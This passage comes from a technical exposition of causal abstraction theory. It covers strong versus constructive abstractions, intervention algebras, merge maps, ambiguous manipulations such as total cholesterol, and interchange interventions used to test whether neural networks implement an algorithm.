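*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) proves the conjecture when both models and the state map τ are linear and effects along different paths never cancel out. Suppose two high-level variables, Y1 and Y2, both depend on a low-level variable X. The high-level model has no cycles, so at least one of them, say Y1, does not affect the other. Setting Y1 should then leave Y2 unchanged. But because τ is linear, fixing Y1 requires fixing every low-level variable that contributes to it, including X, and this disturbs Y2.

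Englberger and Dhami say they have examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. In these examples, a high-level concept corresponds to a direction in a plane, not aligned with either axis, and one intervenes along that direction. Beckers and Halpern's interventions set individual variables, so the examples do not refute their conjecture as they meant it. For instance, if the high-level variables are X1 + X2 and X1 − X2, fixing the sum requires fixing both X1 and X2, which also fixes the difference. The abstraction is not strong because no low-level intervention sets the sum alone.

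However, the following counterexample uses only Beckers and Halpern's interventions. Two lamps, A and B, each have a switch. A's switch can be off or on, and A follows it. B's switch can be off, on or "same", which makes B match A. The low-level model contains only the positions of the switches, which do not affect each other. The high-level model contains only the lamps, and its exogenous variables are the positions the switches would have without intervention. Its equation for B is "off", "on" or "equal to A", depending on that position for B's switch.

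Setting the first switch corresponds to setting lamp A. If the second switch is at "same", lamp B changes with lamp A in both models. Setting the second switch to off or on corresponds to setting lamp B. Setting it to "same" has no high-level counterpart, because it allows exactly the states in which the lamps match. Setting both switches sets both lamps. Every high-level intervention therefore corresponds to a low-level one, and the two routes always agree, so this is a strong abstraction. But both lamps depend on the first switch, so they do not have separate cells. No other state map would make the abstraction constructive either, because lamp A sometimes affects lamp B, while neither switch affects the other.

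Strong abstraction therefore does not imply constructive abstraction without further conditions. Requiring every low-level intervention to have a high-level counterpart would exclude the lamps, but it would also exclude the vote count N, since setting a single vote has no such counterpart. Whether the conjecture is true depends on which conditions one adds.

In the table below, each example from the second row onward satisfies the definition in the row above but not the one in its own row.

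| Definition | What the modeller supplies | What one checks | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | both models with distributions over contexts, both lists of interventions, τ and ω | ω is surjective and preserves order; the two routes give the same distribution | group totals, if someone may set a single vote |
| Uniform transformation | both models, both lists, τ and ω | the same, for every low-level distribution | the wrong payoff for F=0 when T=1 is certain |
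| τ-abstraction | both models, both lists and τ | τ and the context map are surjective; the lists match under the derived ω; the routes agree in every context | the hand-picked ω; the grill with X* |
| Strong τ-abstraction | both models and τ | the same, for every low-level intervention with a counterpart; every high-level intervention has a source | the two energies; the pixel counts; the shared X3 |
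| Constructive abstraction | both models, the cells and their merge maps | strong abstraction, with a separate cell for each high-level variable | the two lamps |

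## How low-level interventions combine into one high-level intervention

So far, every intervention has either fixed a variable or given it a new equation. A technician with access to a machine could also invert whatever a program returns, or overwrite only one digit of its output. Geiger and colleagues work out which operations behave like setting a variable, even when the model has no variable for the thing being set. This is the case for F, because the two-run model contains P and A but no variable for what f returns.

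### Interventionals

Geiger and colleagues define an interventional as a function that takes the old equations of some variables and returns new ones. Hard and soft interventions are special cases that return the same result whatever the old equations are. A hard intervention returns a constant, and a soft intervention returns an equation.

In one example, X is a number from 0 to 9, and Y is true if X is greater than 5. A hard intervention could make Y true regardless of X. A soft intervention could replace Y's equation with "true if X is at most 5". An interventional could negate Y's equation, whatever it is. In this model, applying the soft intervention once gives the same result as applying the negation once. Applying the soft intervention twice still leaves "true if X is at most 5", but a second negation restores the original equation.

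Interventionals can turn a model into any other model with the same variables and values. Another interventional in the same example negates Y's equation and makes X equal 6 when Y is true and 0 when Y is false. The new equations have no solution, because if Y is true, X is 6, which makes Y false, and if Y is false, X is 0, which makes Y true. Applying the operation a second time gives a model with two solutions. Geiger and colleagues allow cyclic models, and use one for the bubble sort algorithm, but an operation like this does not isolate anything one could call a variable.

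### Two properties of setting a variable

Hard interventions on single variables have two properties that interventionals in general lack:

- Settings of different variables commute. Setting the gas and then the flame has the same result as setting the flame and then the gas.
- A second setting of the same variable erases the first. Setting the flame to 1 and then to 2 has the same result as just setting it to 2.

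Flipping a bit violates the second property. Suppose X is 0 or 1, and a flip replaces its equation with 1 minus the old one. Two flips restore the original equation, but they would have the same result as one flip if the second erased the first. Inverting a program's output therefore doesn't count as setting any variable.

Fixing one decimal digit of a number has both properties. If the old equation gives the number n, and d is its digit in the place worth 10^p, then changing that digit to q gives

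n − d·10^p + q·10^p.

For example, setting the tens digit of 4,725 to 9 gives 4,795, and then setting the hundreds digit to 0 gives 4,095. The opposite order gives the same result. Setting the tens digit to 3 afterwards replaces the 9 and gives 4,035. The digits act as separate variables, even though the model represents the whole number with a single variable. Those that haven't been set still follow the old equation, so if a different input would have produced 6,138, setting only the tens digit to 9 gives 6,198. A hard intervention on the number can't do this because it would fix all the digits at once.

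### Intervention algebras

An intervention algebra is a collection of operations that combine in exactly the same way as the hard interventions on some set of variables, which need not appear in the original model. The digit operations and their combinations form an intervention algebra whose variables are the digits.

Geiger and colleagues prove a representation theorem that shows how the two properties produce this structure. The theorem starts with any collection of basic operations, sorted into groups. Each group acts as a variable, and its members are the values. Two finite sequences of these operations count as the same only if the two properties turn one into the other. One can simplify a sequence by deleting every operation that has a later one from the same group, then putting the rest in a fixed order. For example, "tens to 9, hundreds to 0, tens to 3" becomes "hundreds to 0, tens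 to 3". Two sequences are the same exactly when they simplify to the same list. This list has at most one operation from each group, so it sets each variable to at most one value, which makes it a hard intervention.

Assignment statements in a programming language have the same structure as interventions. The command x := 5 overwrites the previous value of x and leaves the other variables unchanged. Geiger and colleagues note that every intervention algebra is equivalent to a system of such assignments.

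The theorem covers sequences of operations that coincide only when the two properties require it. Actual operations may coincide for other reasons, so having the two properties does not guarantee that they form an intervention algebra. For example, "raise X to at least 1" and "raise X to at least 2" commute, and repeating either one changes nothing. In an intervention algebra, they would have to set two different variables with one value each. They do not form one, because performing both has the same effect as performing only the second, whereas setting two variables differs from setting only one of them.

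Soft interventions on single variables do form one, together with their combinations. The "value" that each of them sets is the new equation.

In the two-run model, when the joint settings do(P=1, A=1) and do(P=0, A=0) are applied in sequence, the second overrides the first. Together with the empty intervention, they form an intervention algebra with one two-valued variable, so by this test F behaves like a variable.

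If do(P=1, A=1) counts as setting a single variable, do(A=0) cannot also count as setting a single variable. Carrying out do(P=1, A=1) and then do(A=0) leaves P at 1 and A at 0, whereas the opposite order leaves both at 1. Because the order matters, the two interventions cannot set different variables. They cannot set the same variable either, because do(A=0) would then erase the joint setting completely, and P would follow the program text again. Taken together, all the hard interventions on P and A form an intervention algebra, but its variables are P and A, and a joint setting counts as setting both.

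Composition also gives an order on interventions. One intervention extends another if carrying out the second after the first has no further effect. For hard interventions, this is the order from the definition of an exact transformation. Geiger and colleagues require the interventions on both levels to form intervention algebras and ω to preserve this order. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* describes intervention algebras but uses the older requirement, which needs only the order.

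### One setting that changes several equations

Setting one high-level variable can require coordinated changes to several low-level equations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with two circuits that compute the same output, C, from the same four input bits. In the first circuit, B1 is 1 if the first two bits match, B2 is 1 if the last two match, and C is 1 if B1 and B2 match. In the second circuit, D1 is 1 if the first two bits match, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and C copies D2. No single variable in the second circuit corresponds to B2, but B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 match.

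Setting B1 to 1 in the second circuit requires fixing D1 at 1 and making D2 equal 1 exactly when the last two bits match. Under the paper's own state map, these changes set B1 to 1, although the paper describes them as setting it to 0. Changing D1 alone would not affect the output, because D2 does not depend on D1.

Suppose someone has already set B2 to 0. Setting B1 to 1 must then fix D2 at 0, because D1 and D2 should no longer match. The right change to D2 therefore depends on the equations already in place, so a soft intervention is not enough. With a suitable interventional, the order in which one sets B1 and B2 doesn't matter.

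When the state map is one-to-one and reaches every state of the new model, such operations can be constructed by computing what the old equations give, translating the result into the new variables, overwriting the ones to be set, and translating back. Geiger and colleagues prove that these operations always form an intervention algebra, and that the translated model is an exact transformation of the original. But a one-to-one map only redescribes a system. A high-level model usually leaves out detail, and then its agreement with the original model is no longer guaranteed.

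### Alignments and partial merge maps

Geiger and colleagues call a choice of cells and merge maps an alignment. The cells do not overlap, as before, and every value of a high-level variable must come from at least one combination of values in that variable's cell.

An alignment determines both the state map τ and the intervention map ω, since both come from applying the merge maps cell by cell. In the published version of the theory, ω covers only interventions that set whole cells. A high-level model is a constructive abstraction if it is an exact transformation under these two maps, which the alignment alone does not guarantee.

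Beckers and Halpern require merge maps to be total, so every combination of values in a cell gets a high-level value. Geiger and colleagues allow partial merge maps, so the low-level and high-level models do not have to agree on the effect of setting a cell to a combination that has no high-level value.

The natural merge map for F is defined only when the two runs agree. A total map would also have to assign a value to the two combinations in which they disagree. Neither of these has the same payoff as any combination in which the runs agree, so one setting of F would have two possible payoffs.

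The partial map avoids this, but it still requires the machines to work properly. If the player's machine malfunctions in some context and gives a different output from the predictor's, even the empty intervention leads to a state in which F has no value, and the transformation fails.

A claim of "constructive abstraction" is therefore weaker with partial merge maps, because it does not have to hold for the excluded combinations. Lorenz and Tull return to total maps and define a separate, weaker notion for agreement under interchange interventions, which set part of a system to the value it would have on another input.

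### Marginalisation, variable merge and value merge

Geiger and colleagues prove that one can build any alignment in three steps. Marginalisation drops the variables that the high-level model leaves out. Variable merge turns each remaining cell into a single variable whose value is the list of the old values. Value merge then applies the merge maps, which may map several of these lists to the same value.

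They illustrate the steps with a small neural network that computes the maximum of two positive numbers, X1 and X2. It has three neurons between the inputs and the output. Each applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

- Y1 = ReLU(X1 − X2)
- Y2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- Y3 = ReLU(X1 + X2)

The output is Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + Y3). At most one of Y1 and Y2 is positive, so their sum is the distance between the inputs. Adding this distance to the sum of the inputs and halving the result gives the larger input.

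| Model | Variables between input and output | Equation for Z | Values when X1=3 and X2=5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | Y1, Y2, Y3 | ½(Y1 + Y2 + Y3) | 0, 2, 8; Z=5 |
| After marginalising Y3 | Y1, Y2 | ½(Y1 + Y2 + X1 + X2) | 0, 2; Z=5 |
| After merging Y1 and Y2 | Y* = (Y1, Y2) | ½(Y1 + Y2 + X1 + X2), with Y1 and Y2 read from the pair | (0, 2); Z=5 |
| After merging the values of Y* | Y* = 1 or 0 | X1 if Y*=1, X2 if Y*=0 | 0; Z=5 |

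The last step should make Y* equal 1 when X1 is the larger input. The paper's merge map tests whether Y1 is at least 0, which is always true after ReLU. It has to test whether Y1 is greater than 0. With this correction, the final model gives the right maximum for every pair of inputs.

The models at the first two steps are constructive abstractions of the ones before them. Geiger and colleagues say the same of the third, but this is true only if nobody sets Y1 and Y2. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 5, and someone sets (Y1, Y2) to (2, 0). The network still outputs ½(2 + 0 + 3 + 5) = 5, but this intervention counts as do(Y*=1), for which the final model gives Z = X1 = 3.

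A different equation for Z would not help. Setting the pair to (4, 0) also counts as do(Y*=1), but the network then outputs 6, and the high-level model can give only one value of Z for inputs 3 and 5 when Y*=1. Restricting the merge map to pairs that some input produces would not help either, because inputs 5 and 3 produce (2, 0), and inputs 7 and 3 produce (4, 0).

### How collapsing values can destroy an abstraction

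An earlier version of the paper gives a simpler example of the same kind of failure. A variable X is 0 or 1, and Y = X + 2. The high-level model replaces X with a variable V that has only the value "true", and renames Y to W. Both do(X=0) and do(X=1) then count as do(V=true), but the first makes Y equal 2 and the second makes it 3, so no equation for W can match both results.

Geiger and colleagues use this example to test a recipe for building a high-level model from an alignment. Under the recipe, a value satisfies a high-level variable's equation if it fits at least one low-level state that the alignment maps to the given high-level state. Here W=2 fits the state X=0, Y=2, and W=3 fits the state X=1, Y=3, so the recipe gives a high-level model with two solutions. But if X is 0 without intervention, the low-level model has only one solution, with Y=2, so the high-level model is not a constructive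 abstraction of it.

Merging values can also be harmless. Geiger and colleagues cite an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Crimson and scarlet can become a single value, "red", because the bird pecks at both. Two values can be merged safely if every other variable in the high-level model responds to both in the same way. Y* fails this test because Z depends on how large Y1 is, as well as on whether it is positive.

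F passes the test because merging P and A into a pair loses no information, and the partial merge map then assigns F=1 to only one pair and F=0 to only one other. The map therefore never gives two different combinations of return values the same value of F.

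## Coarse variables that can be set in several ways

F=1 corresponds to a single combination of return values. Most coarse variables have values that correspond to several low-level combinations, and these can differ in their effects. The standard example is total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds of cholesterol in the blood, LDL and HDL. As Rubenstein and colleagues tell the history, researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered the total. Some found that a higher total reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. The explanation they give is that LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. Two diets can raise the total equally, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects. (The argument only needs the two kinds to have different effects, whatever HDL does on its own.)

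*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a hypothetical numerical example about cholesterol. Each kind of cholesterol is low or high, independently of the other, and the total is medium if exactly one kind is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
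| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous if the value of the variable does not determine the values of the underlying causes. In their example, the probability of heart disease in the whole population is 0.484. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium would lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on how the total is set.

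They consider several ways to answer what setting the total to medium would do: reporting both figures, putting probabilities on the underlying settings, or saying "can't tell". Reporting only one figure is misleading, but a randomised trial would do that. A trial of a drug that raises HDL would find 0.1, and nothing in its data would show that another drug could have given 0.8.

Ambiguity also affects causal discovery from observational data. Suppose HDL causes a second disease and LDL causes a third, and a researcher measures all three diseases and the total, but neither HDL nor LDL. The second and third diseases are independent, although each is correlated with the total. If the total caused the second disease, the second and third diseases would normally be correlated, so a standard discovery algorithm concludes that setting the total has no effect on the second disease. But raising the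 total through HDL increases the probability of that disease from 0.2 to 0.9. An algorithm that allows for ambiguous manipulations has to return "can't tell".

Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. In another version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for a low, medium or high total, regardless of how the total is made up. Spirtes and Scheines call this effect on heart disease "determinate", although the effect on the second disease still depends on how the total is set. The researcher can discover this without measuring HDL or LDL, because heart disease is independent of the other two diseases once the total is known. Discovery algorithms usually assume that such independences never result from a coincidence in the numbers, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax this assumption. They left open whether any feasible general algorithm is both correct and informative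 when manipulations may be ambiguous.

### When two settings can share a value

Ambiguity is harmless under the condition that allowed crimson and scarlet to merge into "red": everything else in the high-level model must respond to both settings in the same way. This follows from the agreement of the two routes. If x1 and x2 are settings of one cell X that both count as V=v, then in every context u

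τ(L(u, do(X=x1))) = H(c(u), do(V=v)) = τ(L(u, do(X=x2))).

The two settings may differ only in details that the high-level model leaves out, even when an allowed intervention also sets other cells. Total cholesterol fails this requirement if even one patient would get heart disease from high LDL but not from high HDL, since both diets count as setting the total to medium.

A determinate effect in Spirtes and Scheines' sense is not always enough for a uniform transformation, because their definition concerns probabilities. Suppose high LDL alone and high HDL alone each give 30% of people heart disease, but not the same 30%. A model with only total cholesterol and heart disease can still be an exact transformation, since the overall distribution is the same. It cannot be a uniform one, because whether some patients get heart disease depends on whether LDL or HDL raised the total.

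VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, state the patient-by-patient condition in terms of potential outcomes, the outcomes a person would have under each treatment. Let Y(a, k) be a person's outcome if they receive version k of treatment a, such as an operation by surgeon k. The versions are irrelevant to Y if Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every person and all versions k and k′ of a. VanderWeele and Hernán note that versions can be irrelevant to one outcome and matter for another. A coarse variable may therefore work well in a high-level model until someone adds an outcome for which the versions matter.

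Statisticians often assume that a treatment has no relevant versions, as part of the stable unit treatment value assumption. In *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023), Ibeling and Icard interpret this part as a condition for merging values. For example, doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg of aspirin can become the single value "took aspirin" if each person would have the same outcomes whichever dose they took.

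### Setting a variable to the value it already has

Suppose a healthy patient has a medium total cholesterol level because his HDL is high. A new diet lowers his HDL and raises his LDL, leaving the total unchanged, and he develops heart disease. In terms of total cholesterol, the diet has only set a variable to the value it already had, yet the patient's health has changed.

This cannot happen in a structural causal model without cycles. If a variable already equals x, replacing its equation with the constant x leaves the solution as it was. Ibeling and Icard discuss two principles that such models satisfy:

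- **Composition:** if Y equals y and Z equals z, setting Y to y leaves Z at z.
- **Reversibility:** if setting Z to z makes Y equal y, and setting Y to y makes Z equal z, then Y already equals y when nobody sets either.

Both principles must also hold after any other intervention.

Ibeling and Icard show that merging values can violate both composition and reversibility. In their example, X can be 0, 1 or 2, and Y can be 0 or 1. Without intervention, both are 1. Setting X to 2 makes Y equal 0, while setting Y to 0 leaves X at 1. They then merge the values 1 and 2 of X into a single value, 1. Setting the merged X to 1 can now mean setting the original X to 2, which makes Y equal 0. This violates composition, because X was already 1, so setting it to 1 should have left Y at 1. It also violates reversibility, because setting X to 1 makes Y equal 0 and setting Y to 0 leaves X at 1, so Y should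 be 0 without intervention, but it is 1.

The coarse description exists only because the detailed one omits the result of setting X to the original value 1. If we add that this setting leaves Y at 1, then "setting X to 1" has two results, so no coarse model can include it.

Ibeling and Icard prove that every potential-outcomes model is a constructive abstraction of one that a structural causal model can represent. Missing detail can therefore always explain a violation of composition or reversibility, although the theorem does not show which detail is missing in a particular case.

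### Splitting the variable or restricting the interventions

The most direct response is to split the variable and model LDL and HDL separately. VanderWeele and Hernán consider doing the same for surgery by counting each surgeon's operation as a separate treatment. But the records may not show who operated, and a patient deciding on surgery may have no say in who performs it. A health authority comparing surgery with radiation also cannot send every patient to the best surgeon.

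It is also unclear where to stop splitting. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) point out that cataract operations differ in the time of day, the place, the doctor and the equipment. Another of their examples is trying to make a language model more honest, which developers could do with reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI or other training procedures.

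Alternatively, one can keep the coarse variable and allow fewer ways of setting it. In Jørgensen and colleagues' cholesterol model, LDL and HDL vary independently around 0 with the same variance, and heart disease is a score with mean 2 × LDL − HDL. In the observational data, the expected score is half of total cholesterol (LDL + HDL). An action that raises average LDL by 1 also raises the total by 1, so a model with only the total predicts that the score will rise by 0.5. The score actually rises by 2, so a researcher can refute the model without knowing about LDL.

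If an action raises average LDL by x and average HDL by y, the score rises by 2x − y, while the model with only the total predicts a rise of (x + y)/2. These are equal exactly when x = y, so the model is correct if every allowed action raises both kinds equally.

Such a restriction needs a reason other than the model's success. Suppose a researcher counts an action as an intervention on the total only if it produces the distribution her model predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that every model that fits the observational data passes under this rule, so no experiment can refute any of them.

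They also consider counting only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention, but which way is simplest depends on how one measures simplicity. In their example, two of the three places on the left give a reward. If the simplest way to go left is to pick a place there at random, a person gets the reward with probability 2/3, as the coarse model predicts. If the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, she always walks to the nearest place on the left, which gives no reward.

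### Averaging over the ways of setting it

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, interpret setting a coarse variable as a random choice among low-level settings. Their method compresses a detailed variable X into a coarser one, T, while keeping a chosen amount of control over an outcome Y. An "intervention decoder" p\*(x | t) gives the probability of using the setting x to make T equal t, and the effect is the weighted average

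p(y | do(T=t)) = Σₓ p\*(x | t) p(y | do(X=x)).

The decoder is derived from a prior over low-level settings, and the modeller has to choose that prior. Simoes and colleagues use a uniform prior in practice. For a medium total, this gives equal weight to the two ways of reaching it, through HDL or through LDL, and the probability of heart disease is 0.45. If the weights instead follow the population, where a proportion of 0.12 have a medium total through HDL and 0.32 through LDL, the probability is 0.61. The overall rate is 0.484, so setting everyone's total to medium reduces heart disease under equal weights and increases it under population weights.

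The weights are therefore part of the intervention's definition. If a doctor tosses a fair coin to choose between the two diets, 0.45 is the right prediction for her patients as a group, although each patient has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.8.

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) considers extending causal abstraction with weights of this kind. This would require defining interventions such as "set X to x1 or x2", and he reports Pearl's conclusion that any precise probabilities for them rest on ad hoc assumptions. Averages can also hide connections between effects. In one of Beckers' examples, X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, Y and A both copy X, and a coarse variable records only whether X is at most 40. When X is at most 40, Y and A are each equally likely to be any number from 1 to 40, but they always match. A modeller who averages the two effects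 separately and treats them as independent would expect them to match only one time in 40.

VanderWeele and Hernán take the weights from actual practice. Let K(a) be the version that a person would receive if assigned to treatment a. The overall effect of a compared with a\* is

E[Y(a, K(a))] − E[Y(a\*, K(a\*))].

A trial that randomly assigns patients to surgery or no surgery can estimate the average effect of surgery under the present mix of surgeons, even if nobody records the surgeons' names. The effect may be different if the hospital replaces its surgeons. Without random assignment, the analyst has to adjust for factors such as a patient's health plan, which may affect both whether the patient has surgery and who performs it. Transplants raise the same problem. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (2026) notes that donor livers differ in quality,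 whereas going without a transplant has only one version.

In these examples, a patient first gets a treatment and then a version of it. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013) also cover the reverse order, in which an analyst reduces a detailed variable to a few categories. Total cholesterol is an example of the reverse order, because the body has particular levels of LDL and HDL before anyone adds them up.

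### Ill-posed questions about body mass index

Some researchers would reject the question instead of choosing weights. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that observational studies of obesity and mortality do not support meaningful causal conclusions, partly because they don't specify which interventions on body mass index they compare. *Paper 1*, a reading group's summary of the article, gives two ways to obtain a single "effect of obesity". One is to assume, probably falsely, that every way of changing body mass index has the same effect on mortality. The other is to imagine an intervention that gives obese people the same mix of causes of body weight as people who are not obese, which is unlikely to be feasible.

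Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, note that diets, stomach surgery and limb removal all reduce body mass index. Many participants in the debate agreed that none of these is the obvious way to intervene on it, and Pearl appears to hold that a model can predict an action's effect only if it specifies which variables the action affects and how. Johnston and colleagues find this too strict. A new diet also changes which supermarket aisles people visit and how their kitchens smell, but nobody has to rule out each of these effects before concluding that an overweight person who loses weight on a high-protein diet will lower their risk of heart disease. They suggest that a good model might cover the ordinary methods, diet and surgery, and ignore limb removal.

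Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that even ordinary methods of setting a variable can differ in their consequences. But having several methods does not by itself make a question about the variable's effects ill posed. In the second cholesterol example, the question of how a medium total affects heart disease has a definite answer, although the same question about the second disease does not.

### Changing a whole without changing its parts

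Philosophers have debated whether anyone can intervene on a coarse variable. On James Woodward's account of causation, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and an intervention on X must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Michael Baumgartner objected that this rules out interventions on variables that consist of others. For example, nobody can change total cholesterol without changing LDL or HDL, which themselves affect heart disease. If that counts as bypassing the total, there are no interventions on the total, and on Woodward's account it causes nothing. Baumgartner was arguing against the claim that mental states have effects beyond those of the brain states that realise them.

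Woodward replied that an intervention on a whole may change its parts, and that it makes no sense to demand that an experimenter hold the parts fixed, since no possible experiment could do so. Baumgartner answered that experiments then cannot show whether the whole causes the effect or only the parts do, because every experiment changes both. Woodward also requires the effect to be the same however the parts realise the whole, which is the same condition as for merging values. Total cholesterol fails this condition in the first example and meets it for heart disease in the second.

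The dispute concerns models that contain both a whole and its parts. Beckers excludes these models because he requires every combination of values of two variables to make sense, and low total cholesterol with high LDL does not. In a constructive abstraction, the total replaces LDL and HDL, just as F would replace P and A. An abstraction can therefore show that we can use the total to predict the effects of interventions correctly, but not that the total causes anything beyond what its parts cause.

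### Four ways to make one device return 1

A return value is also made up of lower-level quantities, such as voltages. In five-volt TTL chips, a common type of digital circuit, an input between 2 and 5 volts counts as 1, and one between 0 and 0.8 volts counts as 0. The merge map can ignore the exact voltage because the circuits respond the same way throughout each range. The map is partial because voltages between 0.8 and 2 volts have no reliable value.

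However, the ways of making f return 1 can differ in much more than voltage. Suppose f would return 0 on the player's machine, meaning "take both". The machine compares the expected payoffs, logs the comparison, and writes the result to an output register, the piece of memory that controls which boxes the machine takes. An engineer could make f return 1 in several ways.

She could edit the program text before the run, for example by replacing the program with "return 1". This also changes what the machine returns on other inputs and in later runs, and arguably the machine no longer runs f. She could instead change the input, perhaps to a description in which the transparent box is empty and taking it costs money. The machine then runs f correctly, but on a different problem, and any other program that reads the same input is affected too.

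She could also overwrite the register after f has finished. This leaves the text, the input and the computation as they were, and changes only what later reads the register. Finally, she could cause a fault during the run, such as a flipped bit in one of the expected payoffs. This changes every later step that uses the wrong number, and a less precise fault might damage other data or crash the machine.

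| Method | Return value | Log | Next run of the same program file on the original input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the text | 1 | no comparison | 1 |
| Change the input | 1 | comparison for another problem | 0 |
| Overwrite the register | 1 | original comparison, in favour of two boxes | 0 |
| Cause a temporary fault | 1 | comparison with a wrong number | 0 |

If the predictor has already made its forecast, the opaque box is empty and the payoff is 0 whichever method the engineer uses. A high-level model that includes only the return value and the payoff can therefore treat all four methods as the same intervention, but a model that also includes the log or the next run cannot.

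The payoff also depends on when the engineer edits the text. If the engineer edits it before the predictor copies it, both runs return 1 and the payoff is 1,000,000. If such early edits are allowed interventions, even the smaller model fails, because "make this machine return 1" can lead to either payoff.

Of the four methods, only overwriting the register matches do(A=1) in the two-run model. Editing the text changes the context, and the model has no variables for the input or for faults. The modeller therefore has a reason to restrict the list to overwriting the register, whether or not the high-level model makes correct predictions.

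## Interchange interventions on neural networks

An interchange intervention sets a variable inside a trained neural network by copying in values from another run of the same network. Researchers copy the values because they are long lists of real numbers, and nobody knows in advance which of them mean 1 and which mean 0. An engineer who overwrites an output register, by contrast, knows which bits to write. Many researchers call an interchange intervention "activation patching", although that term can also cover adding noise or setting values to zero.

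Suppose a researcher suspects that some cell of neurons holds the variable V of an algorithm. One test has five steps:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the network on the source input and record the values in the cell.
3. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite the cell with the recorded values and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Do the same in the algorithm: find the value of V on the source input, then run the algorithm on the base input with V set to that value.
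5. Compare the two outputs.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm first computes x + y and then adds z. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), copying the first sum from the source into the base should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Without a swap, the network outputs 6 on the base and 15 on the source, so an output of 12 is good evidence that the copied neurons carry x + y. They also applied the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One, built on the language model BERT, got 88% of a difficult test right and partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm that determines the correct answers. The other, a simpler network that got 46% right, showed no such structure.

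### One swap in the hierarchical equality task

Geiger and colleagues work through a complete example. The input consists of two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The algorithm has two intermediate variables. Y1 is True if the first pair matches, and Y2 is True if the second pair matches. The algorithm then checks whether Y1 and Y2 are the same.

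The network has two input neurons for each shape and eight neurons in its first hidden layer. The first four form the cell for Y1 and the other four the cell for Y2. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights by hand so that the network would implement the algorithm.

To follow the numbers, suppose the input neurons encode a triangle as (0, 1), a square as (2, 0) and a pentagon as (1, 3). The cell for Y1 can then hold the positive and negative parts of the difference between the first two codes. For a square and a triangle, the difference is (2, −1), so the four neurons are 2, 0, 0 and 1. Their sum is the distance between the two codes, which is 0 only if the shapes match. From the two distances, d1 and d2, the later layers compute

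|d1 − d2| − 0.9(d1 + d2).

This number is positive if exactly one pair matches, and zero or negative otherwise. The network therefore answers False if it is positive and True if it is not. (The output labels printed in the paper give the opposite answer for every input.)

| Run | Y1, Y2 in the algorithm | Cell for Y1 | Cell for Y2 | Final number | Answer in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
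| Base: triangle, triangle; triangle, square | True, False | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0.3 | False |
| Source: square, triangle; triangle, triangle | False, True | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3 | False |
| Base, with Y1 from the source | False, False | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 0 | −5.4 | True |

The answer is False on both original inputs, but after the swap neither pair counts as matching, so both models answer True.

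A full check covers every input and every swap. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so each of Y1 and Y2 has 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source. Setting both variables at once, each from its own source, adds 81³ = 531,441 cases. Many of these cases repeat each other, since the cell for Y1 depends only on the first pair of shapes, which has nine possible values. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies the agreement.

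### Building the merge maps from reached values

An interchange intervention sets a cell only to values that the cell takes on some input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as an advantage over adding noise or inserting constants. This also means that the source input and the algorithm fully determine what the copied values mean, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) points out.

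The researcher therefore has to supply only the cells and how the input neurons encode the algorithm's inputs. To build the merge map for an intermediate variable, she runs both models on every input and maps the neuron values in its cell to the variable's value on the same input. In the example, 2, 0, 0, 1 maps to Y1=False because a square and a triangle produce it, and 0, 0, 0, 0 maps to Y1=True. No input produces 5, 5, 5, 5, so it doesn't map to any value of Y1.

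This construction is ill defined if two inputs produce the same values in a cell but different values of the variable. Suppose the code for a pentagon were (0, 3) and the cell for Y1 contained only its first two neurons, which compare the first numbers in the codes. Both neurons would be 0 for two triangles, which match, and also for a triangle and a pentagon, which do not. The merge map would have to send a pair of zeros to both True and False, so the algorithm would not be an abstraction of the network under this choice of cells.

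A well-defined merge map is still weak evidence, because it gives the right value on every ordinary input by construction. It would exist even for neurons that record whether the first pair matches but have no effect on the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues criticize probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's neurons, for the same reason. A swap would show that such neurons have no effect, because copying their values from one input's run into another's would leave the output unchanged.

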